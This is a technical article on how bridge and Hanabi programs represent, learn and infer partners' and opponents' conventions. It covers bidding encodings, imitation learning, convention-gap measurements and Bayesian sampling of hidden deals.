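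Even a rare omission from the bidding database can cause frequent errors, because GIB chooses between close bids by using the database to simulate the rest of the auction. In Ginsberg's example, the database recommends a foolish action whenever anybody bids seven diamonds. A program that only looked up its bids would seldom encounter this fault, but GIB would often bid seven diamonds because its simulated opponents always blunder in reply. Real opponents would not make the same mistake.

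Developers can avoid writing a new database for every system by making one database adjustable. *Bridge Bot Analyzer* describes a rule-based program that loads a separate convention card for each partnership and can report the meaning of any bid. If the developer has already written rules for all of a new system's conventions, entering the system mostly means choosing settings. According to its website, the program misinterprets less than 0.1 per cent of hands, presumably when the bids follow its own rules. For play against other programs, *Automatic bidding with other bridge bots* advises users to pick a card that matches the other program's style.

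### What goes into a bidding network

Neural networks have largely replaced rules in research on bidding, and a network can use only what is in its input. Rong and colleagues record the auction in 318 bits, one for each place in the longest auction that could still be going on. There can be three passes before the first bid. Each of the 35 bids can then be followed by at most eight other calls before the next bid (pass, pass, double, pass, pass, redouble, pass, pass), and

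3 + 35 × 9 = 318

Lockhart and colleagues use 480 numbers for the whole input.

| What the numbers record | How many |
|---|---|
| Phase of the game (always bidding) | 2 |
| Vulnerability (always the same) | 2 |
| Which players passed before the first bid | 4 |
| Which player made each bid | 140 |
| Which player doubled each bid | 140 |
| Which player redoubled each bid | 140 |
| The agent's own cards | 52 |

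These numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole auction, but they don't record what any call meant to the player who made it. An opening bid of one club sets the same number to 1 whether it shows clubs or a strong hand with any suits. Lockhart and colleagues' first network learned from a million Yellow Card deals, so it treats every opponent as a Yellow Card player. Its input has no place for the opponents' convention card.

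Write x for the agent's cards, h for the auction so far, a for the agent's next call and s for a description of the systems in use. These networks learn a policy of the form

π(a | x, h)

while an agent that can use a convention card needs

π(a | x, h, s)

If the input still omits s, training on many systems only produces the kind of mixture mentioned earlier. For a network that imitates players who know the system, the mixture is

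π(a | x, h) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | x, h) π(a | x, h, s)

where P(s | x, h) is the share of the training examples with those cards and that auction in which the system was s. Suppose that a certain hand should pass over a natural one club and bid two spades over a strong one, and that 70 per cent of the examples are natural. The network will learn to pass 70 per cent of the time and bid two spades 30 per cent of the time against both. Data from human games probably has this problem. BBO's *AI Evolution in the World of Bridge* describes a network trained on 100 million hands from American club games, whose players surely did not all use one system.

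Later calls in an auction sometimes reveal the opponents' bidding system, and a network can learn to infer the system from them. But the network's input covers only the current deal, so it can't carry that inference over to the next one.

A record of the moves in Hanabi can leave out much of their meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) replayed 9,017 human plays from two-player games. Before each play, they calculated the exact probability that the card would fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The plays failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated, and the difference was 46 points for cards that no hint had pointed to. Conventions don't explain the whole gap, since a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. Still, an agent that recorded only the literal hints would have badly misjudged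 what these players knew.

### Two ways to supply the missing system

One remedy is to train a separate policy for each bidding system and load the one that matches the opponents' system. The search that Lockhart and colleagues use already allows a different network for each player. A network trained on real bidding also learns habits that never appear on a convention card, such as how often a pair bids a borderline game.

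Training a network on the opponents' system requires data, and a convention card received a month in advance does not include a million deals bid in that system. A rule-based program that plays the system could generate them, and the makers of Bridge Bot Analyzer suggest using their program for this. But somebody still has to write the rules, and the network will learn any mistakes in them. Changing even one response to one convention also requires another network, and a card with twenty yes-or-no options can describe more than a million systems.

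The bidding system of BEN, an open-source bridge program, exists only in a neural network. In the forum thread *Ben on BBO*, one of its developers explains that nobody programmed one notrump to mean 15 to 17 points; BEN imitates the bidding in its training data. Its published *Convention card* is GIB's because GIB supplied the training hands, though BEN can be trained on any other system. The version on BBO also relies on GIB to explain its bids to opponents, so wherever the network has failed to copy GIB exactly, the explanation describes GIB's bidding rather than BEN's. *Bridge Engine* (Dali, 2022), a guide that the developers have kept updating, also lists understanding explanations of bids among the things BEN cannot yet do.

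The other remedy is a single network that takes a description of the system as extra input. It can learn once what all systems have in common, such as the value of a long trump suit, and then learn only how the differences matter. A new convention card needs no new training if it combines features already seen in training. The description can be small. At ten numbers per call, the fifteen openings from one club to three notrump take 150 numbers for each side.

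That leaves out all the replies, and a full system would take far more. A smaller design attaches a meaning only to calls that players have made, much as a human player asks about a bid when it comes up. But the network then has no information about the bids the player chose not to make. If an opponent bids two hearts, it may matter a great deal whether three hearts was available to show a better hand.

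A network of this kind needs training deals from many systems, each with an accurate description attached, and it will be unreliable on conventions unlike any in that data. It may also learn to ignore the description. If 95 per cent of the training deals use one system, the network can do quite well without using the description at all. A builder can test for this by swapping the descriptions of two systems and checking whether the bidding changes.

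### Entering a strong club

An opponent's card might list "1 club: 16+ points, any shape, artificial, forcing". Tian and colleagues describe this opening as typical of Precision, one of the two main styles that experts play. (The other is natural bidding, in which a bid usually shows length in the suit it names.) The 2002 championship banned it.

The program first needs to know when the entry applies. Here it is the first bid of the auction, in any seat and at any vulnerability. The ranges are 16 to 37 points, the most a hand can hold, and 0 to 13 cards in every suit. If the program normally assumes at least three clubs, it has to drop that assumption. "Forcing" means that opener's partner must bid even with a hopeless hand unless an opponent bids first, so partner's next bid may show no strength at all. As a Full Disclosure record, the entry would look like this:

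`001C=YNNNNNN50816+ any shape`

The two zeros mean any seat and any vulnerability, Y means artificial, 5 means forcing, and 08 means "zero or more clubs". The point range is free text.

The record is now complete, but the program's picture of the system is not. If all hands with 16 or more points open one club, the other openings deny such a hand. Let O(c) be the set of hands that fit the card's entry for opening c, and S the set of hands with 16 or more points. For every opening except one club, the true meaning is

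O′(c) = O(c) − S

that is, the hands that fit the entry with the strong ones removed. One heart might appear on both a natural card and a strong club card as "five hearts, 11+ points", yet the second player cannot have more than 15. The builder has to check for exceptions, because some pairs open very strong, evenly spread hands with two notrump instead.

The new entry rules out opening one club on hands of 11 to 15 points with long clubs, but it doesn't specify what to open instead, so the program also needs the entries for the other bids. In the table, the Yellow Card column follows a sample file in *BML*, a forum post about a simple language for writing down systems. The other column shows a typical strong club system.

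| Opening | Yellow Card | Strong club system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 club | 11+ points, three or more clubs | 16+ points, any shape |
| 1 diamond | 11+ points, three or more diamonds | 11–15 points, perhaps only two diamonds |
| 1 heart | 11+ points, five or more hearts | 11–15 points, five or more hearts |
| 1 notrump | 15–17 points, evenly spread | 13–15 points, evenly spread |
| 2 clubs | Artificial and very strong | 11–15 points, long clubs |

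A single artificial bid has changed every line, so a network trained only on the Yellow Card will misinterpret this opponent's one heart as well as the one club.

Last comes the pass. A player who passes as dealer holds a hand that fits none of the openings, so its meaning is whatever remains after removing all of them:

pass = all hands − (O′(1 club) ∪ O′(1 diamond) ∪ …)

The strong club by itself hardly affects what a pass shows, because a natural player with 16 points would also have opened. The minimum strength of the other openings matters more. If this pair opens all hands with 11 points, while natural players pass the poorer ones, a pass from this pair shows a slightly weaker hand. The formula is also a useful check on the encoding. If the builder deals random hands and finds that many with 14 points and six clubs are classified as passes, the encoding is missing the two-club opening.

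### Gaps, defaults and conflicts

Two descriptions of the same system can disagree. In the BML sample, a Yellow Card opening of one heart shows 11 or more points, whereas Yeh and Lin's summary gives a minimum of 12. Both are plausible, since players often open a good 11 and pass a bad 12, but a program that treats the minimum as exact will rule out hands that opponents actually hold.

Missing entries are more common. Each Full Disclosure record must spell out its whole sequence, including passes, so files grow quickly. In the forum thread on the format, the user Zelandakh reports hitting the size limit for sharing a file after entering almost nothing about auctions in which both sides bid. The site displayed a confirmation that the card had been shared, but the opponents never saw the explanations.

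A blank entry may mean that the call is natural, that the partners have never discussed it, or that they lacked the room or patience to fill it in. A program needs a default for such gaps. GIB's simulations, for example, assume a pass when the database offers no bid. When interpreting an opponent's call, it is safer to record the meaning as unknown and allow a wide range of hands than to assume the meaning from the program's own system, which is risky once the card departs from that system. After a strong one club, for instance, a reply of one diamond usually shows a weak hand, regardless of its diamond length. A builder training a network on descriptions can hide entries at random so that the network learns to cope with incomplete cards.

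Conflicts arise when one hand fits two entries. A human reader can sometimes settle them from the free text, as in Left2Right's example of a player who "usually" opens one club with three cards in each minor suit (clubs and diamonds). A program could turn "usually" into a probability, but the card does not give one. People can also interpret the form differently, so two careful players could give opposite answers for the same agreement. Left2Right explained one yes-or-no field as marking bids that suggest defending. Another user, mgoetze, replied that this was totally wrong and that the field records whether the opponents might be left to play their contract undoubled.

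### Language models and written conventions

A model that can read ordinary text might avoid much of this work. The best evidence comes from Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 play with agents trained to imitate people who used the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies popular on hanab.live. One prompt gave the model only the state of the game, and the other added a description of the H-Group's Level 1 conventions. Each average comes from 100 games.

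| | Without the conventions | With the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 5.43 | 9.91 |
| Three players | 14.38 | 14.62 |

The text nearly doubled the two-player score. The three-player difference is too small to mean much with so few games. Even with the conventions, at least half of the two-player games scored zero, which happens when the team makes its third mistake. For comparison, an agent trained without any human data averaged 21.04 with the same two-player partners.

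It is hard to tell from the scores where the model went wrong. It may have misunderstood the text, or understood it but lost track of which cards the hints had touched. The description may also have been too short. Dizdarević and colleagues stress that players mix and adapt the H-Group conventions, which are not a single strategy, so the model could not learn from the text exactly what its partner was doing. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

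Newer models can still fail when nobody has stated which conventions apply. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a small version of Hanabi in which one mistake ends the game. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 held a red 1 that it could play and a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" again to point out the red card. GPT 5.2 took the hint to mean that both cards were playable and chose the older one, which was the useless yellow. Its reasoning followed a common human convention called Good Touch, under which players hint only at cards that will eventually be played, but Gemini 3 Pro's hint did not follow that convention. A one-line written agreement about the convention might have prevented the mistake.

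Nobody appears to have published a test of language models on bridge convention cards, though one would be fairly easy to set up. A researcher could give a model a card and an auction, ask what range of points and suit lengths each call shows, and compare the answers with those of a rule-based program using the same card. Reading opponents' convention cards may also suit language models better than playing Hanabi, because the model would only have to translate each card into constraints or rules before the match. A person could then check the result before another program used it.

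## Learning agreements that nobody has written down

Convention cards don't cover most auctions, and many partnerships have no card that a program could read. But there is often a record of the deals they have played. The record includes all four hands as well as the calls, so a program can check what a player held each time they opened two hearts.

### Imitating recorded calls

The usual way to learn from such records is imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what the recorded players did. Each training example consists of a player's cards x, the auction so far h and the call a that the player chose. The network gives every possible call a probability, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss

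L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log π(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i</sub>)

The loss for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the player's actual call. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

Lockhart and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 1,024 units on decisions drawn at random from their million WBridge5 deals, 16 at a time for 200,000 steps. The network predicted 93.9 per cent of WBridge5's calls on deals it had not trained on. They also tried making it predict partner's cards as a side task, which didn't help.

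That figure slightly overstates the network's skill, because many calls are easy to predict. Rong and colleagues report in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* that more than half the calls in their expert records are passes. If the same is true of WBridge5's deals, even a network that predicted every pass correctly would have missed more than 12 per cent of the other calls. But a wrong prediction may still be a sensible call, as Dizdarević and colleagues point out for Hanabi, where several human-like moves are often possible.

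Rong and colleagues' network was most accurate on each side's first bid, which they attribute to the clear rules for openings and replies. It was more accurate on low bids than on high ones, because low bids are far more common in the records. A convention card is also most likely to cover openings and first replies, so imitation is weakest in much the same places as the card.

### Why mixed records cause trouble

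As noted earlier, a network that imitates players of several systems learns a mixture of them. The loss function explains why. Suppose that a share p of the recorded players make a certain call in some situation, and the network gives that call probability q. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p, the proportion in the records.

The mixture is worse for a partnership than for one player. Suppose that 70 per cent of pairs play system A and 30 per cent play system B, and that both systems use a certain bid equally often but with different meanings. In the records, partners always agree on the meaning. Two copies of the clone choose separately, so they agree with probability

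0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

and misunderstand each other the other 42 per cent of the time. Always taking the most likely call does not reliably solve the problem. If A players supply most of the records of one auction and B players most of another, the clone will open by one system and later continue by the other.

Similar trouble arises outside card games. *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2019) describes an early study in which pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that the researchers found it more practical to learn from only one flight. A bridge researcher could likewise learn from just one pair's records, but few pairs have enough recorded deals.

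Records that mix different systems can still give a network a useful start. Rong and colleagues trained a network on about a million tournament games from twenty years of expert play, which must have included many systems, and then improved it through self-play. Self-play can settle on one set of meanings, but possibly not one that any human pair uses.

### Sorting players by system

One way to avoid the mixture is to group similar players and train a network on each group. *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (2020) describes a test of this on the video game StarCraft II, in which a standard clustering method divided the recorded games into three groups. In bridge, a researcher could describe each pair by the hands on which they make common calls. Pairs who play a strong one club would stand out quickly. But clustering ignores differences within a group, according to *Inferring Personalized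 Bayesian Embeddings*. Two pairs who both play a strong club may disagree about nearly everything else.

Sriraman and colleagues use the rows of the cross-play table to group policies by whom they cooperate well with. This is closer to what matters, though somebody still has to choose the number of groups. The method also requires policies that can play with any partner on demand. A record contains only the partnerships that happened, so a researcher working from one would first have to clone every pair.

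The alternative to groups is a latent code, a short list of numbers that describes how a particular player behaves. The policy becomes π(a | s, c), where s is the situation and c is the code. *InfoGAIL* (2017) finds codes without labels showing who played which game. It rewards the network for actions that make the code easy to recover, so different codes come to represent different styles. However, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can erase the information that separates one style from another if it forces the codes too strongly towards a standard distribution.

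When the records identify the players, the network can learn a code for each one. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) multiply a player's code by a matrix that depends on the situation to get a score for each action. For a new player, they fit only the code and leave the part of the network that produces the matrix unchanged.

To find out how long the code needs to be, they tested 16 agents that had separately learned a simple matching game with 1,000 situations and ten actions in each. Codes of one, two or three numbers fitted the agents' behaviour about equally badly, with a loss of around 38. With four numbers the loss fell to 22, and longer codes did no better. Sixteen agents trained by the same method are probably more alike than sixteen bridge pairs, but the agreements in a bridge system are also linked. A pair whose one club is strong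 will almost certainly limit its other openings, so a code could predict calls that the pair has not yet made. In bridge the code should mostly describe the pair, since partners share their agreements, with perhaps a small addition for each player's judgement.

### Separating skill from convention

Much of what a good player does has nothing to do with agreements. An ace is worth having in any system. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, build this distinction into the network. A task module, shared across all partners, produces action probabilities g(a | s) and a summary z of the situation. Each partner i has a separate module g<sub>i</sub>, and the agent's policy with that partner is proportional to the product:

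π<sub>i</sub>(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × g<sub>i</sub>(a | z)

Many different pairs of modules could give the same product, so nothing yet makes the task module learn only the task. Training therefore adds a penalty,

D(s) = Σ<sub>a</sub> | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(a | s) |

which pulls the task module towards the average of the agent's policies with its n partners.

In the restaurant game, suppose one of the three restaurants has closed, and half the agent's partners go to Luigi's and half to Fabio's. The task module learns probabilities of 0.5 for each open restaurant and 0 for the closed one. If the module for one partner gives Luigi's 0.9 and Fabio's 0.1, the normalized product of the two modules does too. When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the task module and starts a new partner module, so it can avoid the closed restaurant before it learns which of the other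 two to choose.

The method also assumes that partners keep their conventions when the task changes slightly. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues tested this on 23 pairs of people, who scored when both picked the same good option. After five practice tries, the pairs moved to a new task. They matched much more often on the first attempt when the same two options were still good than when a new pair of options was good. In tests with artificial partners, agents with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners in a similar choice game, a block-placing game and one-colour Hanabi.

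These agents learned by playing with their partners, not from records, and they knew which partner they had. The theory also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is unrelated to their choice in another. This assumption fits bridge poorly, because agreeing to play a strong club opening changes the meaning of every other opening. The code in the 2022 paper relies on such connections, so it seems the better model of a bidding system. The separation is still attractive when records are scarce, because a network could learn the value of cards from everybody's deals and use one pair's deals only to learn that pair's agreements.

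### Measuring what a hint conveys

A network can predict a convention without giving any indication of what the convention is. In Hanabi, researchers can look for conventions directly, by comparing how often plays fail with the risk calculated from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Over N plays, the convention gap that Fukushima and colleagues measure is

gap = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> − (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>

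where p<sub>i</sub> is the literal probability that play i fails, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 or the blue 4 will fit. Excluding copies the player can see, the card could be any of eight: two blue 4s and one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Three of these would succeed and five would fail, so p is 5/8. The full calculation covers the whole hand at once, because a hint about one card can affect the odds for another. If players succeed much more often than three times in eight with such cards, they are getting information from somewhere else.

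Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player relies only on what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices depend on the player's hidden cards only through their literal results. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets the last condition, but one who prefers to point out playable cards does not. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

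The human gap of 26 points mentioned earlier comes from 425 games by 155 players on hanab.live. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed an older experiment in which people played with three AI agents, and simulated games between rule-based programs.

| Players | Literal risk of failure | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
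| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Programs with programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as prompts for action. Outer simply gives informative hints. People took similar literal risks with all three, but failed about twice as often with Outer as with Intentional. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure with Full. The gap is therefore a property of the partnership, and the same player may have a large gap with one partner and a small one with another.

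The programs' gap is near zero largely because they play cautiously. In 82 per cent of their plays, the card was literally certain to succeed, so no gap was possible.

Partners who tend to hint at playable cards may explain part of the human gap, but the players receiving the hints seem to have contributed too. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6 per cent of their plays would have failed. They chose cards with a higher literal risk, and only 5.3 per cent failed.

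### Which conventions people and agents share

A follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), broke the gap down by situation and compared the same human games with agents trained by off-belief learning. At level 1, this method trains an agent to read past actions only for their literal content. At each higher level, the agent learns to interpret actions as if an agent one level below had taken them. The overall gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, still below the human figure.

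| When the player played the card | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint that touched it | +1.0 | +40.3 | +40.9 |
| Right after a number hint that touched it | +3.7 | +11.9 | +20.1 |
| Some time after a hint that touched it | +1.3 | +6.4 | +16.8 |
| With no hint on it, as the newest card | −13.9 | +23.5 | +48.8 |
| Right after a colour hint on a different card | not estimated | +13.7 | +61.3 |

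(The last row overlaps with others.) People and level 5 share the convention in the top row, where a colour hint means "play this". That convention accounts for about three-quarters of level 5's total gap.

The bottom row shows the clearest difference. People who use hanab.live teach each other a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get a partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, a player responded to a colour hint on one card by immediately playing another card that had received no hint. The literal risk averaged 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of the plays failed. Level 5 rarely makes such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that its training may not allow for hints of this kind, because Level 5 interprets every hint as coming from a lower-level agent that does not use finesses.

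Level 5 averaged 24.16 points out of 25 and the human pairs averaged 18.52, so people's larger gap does not mean that they play better. The human pattern was almost the same in 1,858 other games from the site (a correlation of 0.97), but those players came from the same community, and people elsewhere may have quite different habits.

A large gap also doesn't show how much a convention adds to the score. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint on it, the average score fell by only about 2 points, because the agents often played the card a turn later. Forbidding them to play cards known only by colour at any time lowered the score by 5.8 points. Similarly, blocking eight kinds of play together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each kind separately added up to only 0.77. An agent can often replace one convention with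 another, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will underestimate their combined effect.

### What clones lose

Fukushima and Puphal also trained a clone on 1,700 human games. It learned the common convention well. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint on that card, its gap was +59.9, slightly above level 5's +56.8. But on plays that followed a colour hint on a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for humans. The clone had learned that people sometimes play a newest card that no hint has touched, but it had not learned when to do so, and 95.5 per cent of these plays failed.

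A clone of level 5, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of level 5's conventions, so the method works. Fukushima and Puphal attribute the human clone's losses to rarity. Plays of the newest card without a hint made up only about 1 per cent of the human data, so a clone could get all of them wrong and lose about one percentage point of accuracy. A bidding network that predicts 93.9 per cent of calls could also get rare conventions wrong.

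The test was rather hard on the clone, though. Every game it played with a copy of itself scored zero, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with level 5, which seldom uses finesses. A person who treated level 5's hints as finesses would probably fail too. The clone plays these cards badly with level 5, but the experiment can't fully establish whether that is because it forgot the convention or because level 5 was an unsuitable partner. Larger datasets may also help. Dizdarević and colleagues cloned their stand-ins for human players from 147,621 games and then refined them, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test those stand-ins.

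### What the records cannot settle

Even a perfect learner cannot recover an agreement that never came up in the deals it learned from. If a convention occurs once in 2,000 deals and a program has records of 300 deals played by a pair, there is an 86 per cent chance that the records contain no example of it.

More often, the records contain examples that fit several agreements. Suppose a player has opened one notrump twelve times, always with 15 to 17 points. If the true range were 14 to 17, only about 64 per cent of the hands would have at least 15 points, so twelve in a row would be very unlikely:

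0.64<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.005

But perhaps the player opens one heart instead whenever the hand includes five hearts, the choice that the Yellow Card leaves open. About 8 per cent of evenly spread hands have five hearts. Even if the player has no such exception, the chance of seeing none among twelve is

0.92<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.37

so the records hardly help. Twelve examples can establish the range quite well while leaving the exception unresolved.

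Deception is harder still. Hanabi players have no reason to mislead each other, so the two Hanabi studies offer no evidence on it. If a bridge player opens one spade with only two spades, the record does not show whether this was a mistake, a bluff or a secret agreement. Partner's calls are the best clue. If partner repeatedly bids less than their hand is worth after such openings, they may be allowing for the bluff, which would make it an agreement under Law 40. Bluffs are also easy to miss, because a player who bluffs on 3 per cent of openings has about a 5 per cent chance of making no bluffs in a hundred openings.

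Knowledge of the game can narrow the possibilities. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, assume that the recorded players follow some equilibrium, so a learner can ignore every policy that could not be part of one. Listing the equilibria and choosing the one that best fits the records is impractical in a large game, so they train by self-play and add a reward for matching the recorded actions. In a traffic game with ten drivers, self-play alone might settle on either side of the road. With a few observations of each driver, the combined method learned the correct side, while imitation alone did not learn to drive well from the same data. The assumption is riskier in bridge, where a pair may keep a poor agreement for years out of habit. A learner that assumes sensible play could attribute to them a better agreement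 that they have never used.

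## Inferring hidden cards from opponents' calls

An agent can take a model of its opponents' system from a convention card or learn one from records. The model gives the probability of each call for a given hand. At the table, the agent observes a call and must work backwards to infer the caller's hand.

### Bayes' rule for calls

Write y for an opponent's hand, h for the auction so far, a for the call and s for the system. P(y) is the probability of the hand before the call. Then

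P(y | a, h, s) = P(y) π(a | y, h, s) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> P(y′) π(a | y′, h, s)

The probability of each hand after a call is proportional to how common the hand is multiplied by how often a player of this system would make the call with it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A whole auction involves several hands, and they are linked, since two players can't hold the same card. It is easier to work with complete deals. If d is a deal of the cards that the agent can't see, then after n calls

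P(d | auction, s) ∝ P(d) × π(a<sub>1</sub> | d<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) × … × π(a<sub>n</sub> | d<sub>n</sub>, h<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>)

where d<sub>1</sub> is the hand that the deal gives to whoever made the first call, h<sub>1</sub> is the auction before that call, s<sub>1</sub> is that player's system, and so on. The agent can leave its own calls out of the product, because its own cards are the same in every deal.

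### One club in two systems

West opens one club. In a natural system, this shows 12 to 21 points and at least three clubs. In a strong club system, it shows 16 or more points and any shape. About 34.4 per cent of all hands have 12 to 21 points and 9.3 per cent have 16 to 21, so for a natural opener

P(16 or more points) = 0.0934 / 0.3439 ≈ 0.27

| | Natural | Strong club |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 16 or more points | 27% | 100% |
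| Average points | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| Chance of fewer than three clubs | 0% | 30% |
| Share of all hands that fit | 24% | 10% |

These figures come from a simplified calculation. It uses frequencies for a hand dealt from the full pack, although the agent can see thirteen of the cards, and it treats points and club length as unrelated. It also assumes that West opens one club on every hand that fits, whereas a natural player opens many of them with something else. If West opened one notrump on half the hands with 15 to 17 points, for instance, the 27 per cent would fall to 22.

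Now suppose the agent is next to call, with 5 points and six spades. It can pass or jump to two spades, mainly to use up the opponents' bidding room. The other three players have 35 points between them. If West averages 14.4 and the other two share the rest equally, the opponents average 24.7 together, just short of the 25 or so that usually produce a game bonus. If West averages 17.6, they average 26.3, and the agent's partner has less. The jump is therefore more attractive against a strong club.

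To put (invented) numbers on it, say that the jump gains 2 IMPs when West has 16 or more points and loses 1 IMP otherwise. If q is the chance of 16 or more, the jump is worth

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

This is −0.19 IMPs when q = 0.27 and +2 IMPs when q = 1. An agent that interprets a strong club pair's calls as natural will pass and give up 2 IMPs.

The opponents' system also matters when the agent has a good hand. An agent with 14 points could still be on a side with 25 after a natural opening, but not after a strong club, because West then has at least 16 of the 40 points, which leaves at most 24 for the agent's side.

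### When the system is uncertain

If the agent doesn't know which system West plays, it can average over the possibilities:

P(d | auction) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | auction) P(d | auction, s)

The weights are the probabilities of the systems after the auction, and they follow from Bayes' rule as well:

P(s | auction) ∝ P(s) P(auction | s)

Say that 70 per cent of pairs in the event play the natural system and 30 per cent the strong club. A natural player opens one club on 24 per cent of hands, by the figures above, and a strong club player on 10 per cent. Hearing one club therefore lowers the chance of a strong club system from 30 per cent to about 15. The chance that West has 16 or more points is then

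0.85 × 0.27 + 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.38

and the jump to two spades is worth +0.14 IMPs. A modest chance of a strong club is enough to reverse the decision. An agent that forgot to update the 30 per cent would arrive at 0.49 instead of 0.38, although that mistake would be smaller in practice, since real natural players open one club much less often than 24 per cent. Over many deals, the same formula can identify a pair's system.

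### Sampling deals that fit the auction

There are about 8.45 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to deal the 39 cards that a bidder can't see. That is too many to go through, so programs work with a sample. The search used by Lockhart and colleagues obtains its sample as follows.

1. Deal the unseen cards at random to the other three players.
2. Take the first call of the auction. Find its probability according to the model of the player who made it, given the hand that player has in this deal. Continue with that probability, and otherwise throw the deal away.
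3. Do the same for every later call, including the passes. Keep the deal if it survives them all.
4. Stop after keeping 1,000 deals or trying 100,000.
5. Average whatever is of interest over the deals kept.

The agent keeps each deal with a probability equal to the product in the formula for complete deals, so more likely deals appear more often in the sample. It estimates the chance that East has the king of clubs as the fraction of kept deals in which East has it.

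Here are three deals for an agent sitting South with 9 points, after West opens one club, North passes and East bids one heart. The probabilities are invented, and each product multiplies those of West's, North's and East's calls, in that order.

| West | North | East | Natural model | Strong club model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points, four clubs | 9 points | 9 points, five hearts | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 | 0 |
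| 18 points, two clubs | 4 points | 9 points, five hearts | 0 | 1 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 |
| 12 points, three clubs | 13 points, one club | 6 points, four hearts | 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0 |

In the third deal, West and East have good natural bids, but the deal is rarely kept because North, with 13 points and one club, would nearly always have doubled.

The number of deals kept depends on how probable the auction is under the models. If the auction has a probability of 1 in 1,000 given the agent's cards, about 100 of 100,000 deals remain. Lockhart and colleagues also set 100 deals as the minimum for play at the table. With fewer, their agent ignores the search and bids directly from its network.

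Another way to get a sample is to deal only within limits on points and suit lengths, as Ginsberg's program GIB does, which wastes fewer deals. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for Skat, a German game in which one player, the soloist, plays against two defenders. The program keeps every deal it samples, usually 20,000, and weights each by the product of the modelled probabilities. This uses rare deals more efficiently, but the program took about five times as long per move as one that predicted each card's location separately.

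In *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) prove that in some games, finding even one history that fits what the players have seen is intractable. This isn't a problem in a bridge auction, because a call's legality never depends on the caller's cards. Every deal therefore remains possible, and only the player models make some deals unlikely. For the card play, where the rules do exclude some deals, Solinas and colleagues start from one deal that fits and move step by step to similar ones. They too assume that the players' policies are known.

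A network can also learn to predict hidden cards directly. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) describes one for Hanabi that predicts the cards in a player's own hand one at a time, from oldest to newest, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. It never has to discard a deal, but it learns from the games of one fixed policy, so that policy's conventions are built into its predictions.

The card-by-card method can represent how holding one card changes the chance of holding another, which is lost when each card gets a separate probability. For the two-diamond opening that shows six hearts or six spades, separate probabilities would add up to about four cards in each suit, the sort of hand that the call rules out. Rebstock and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on Skat, which could not represent a player who held one of two jacks but not both.

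### What a wrong model does to the sample

If West uses a strong club system and the agent applies a natural model to a one club opening, the agent rejects about a third of West's possible hands because they contain fewer than three clubs or more than 21 points. When West holds one of these hands, the agent always rejects the true deal. In the other two-thirds of cases the agent can keep the true deal, but weaker openings outnumber strong ones in its sample by nearly three to one. The opposite mistake is worse, because a strong club model rejects every natural one club opening with fewer than 16 points, which is about 73 per cent of them.

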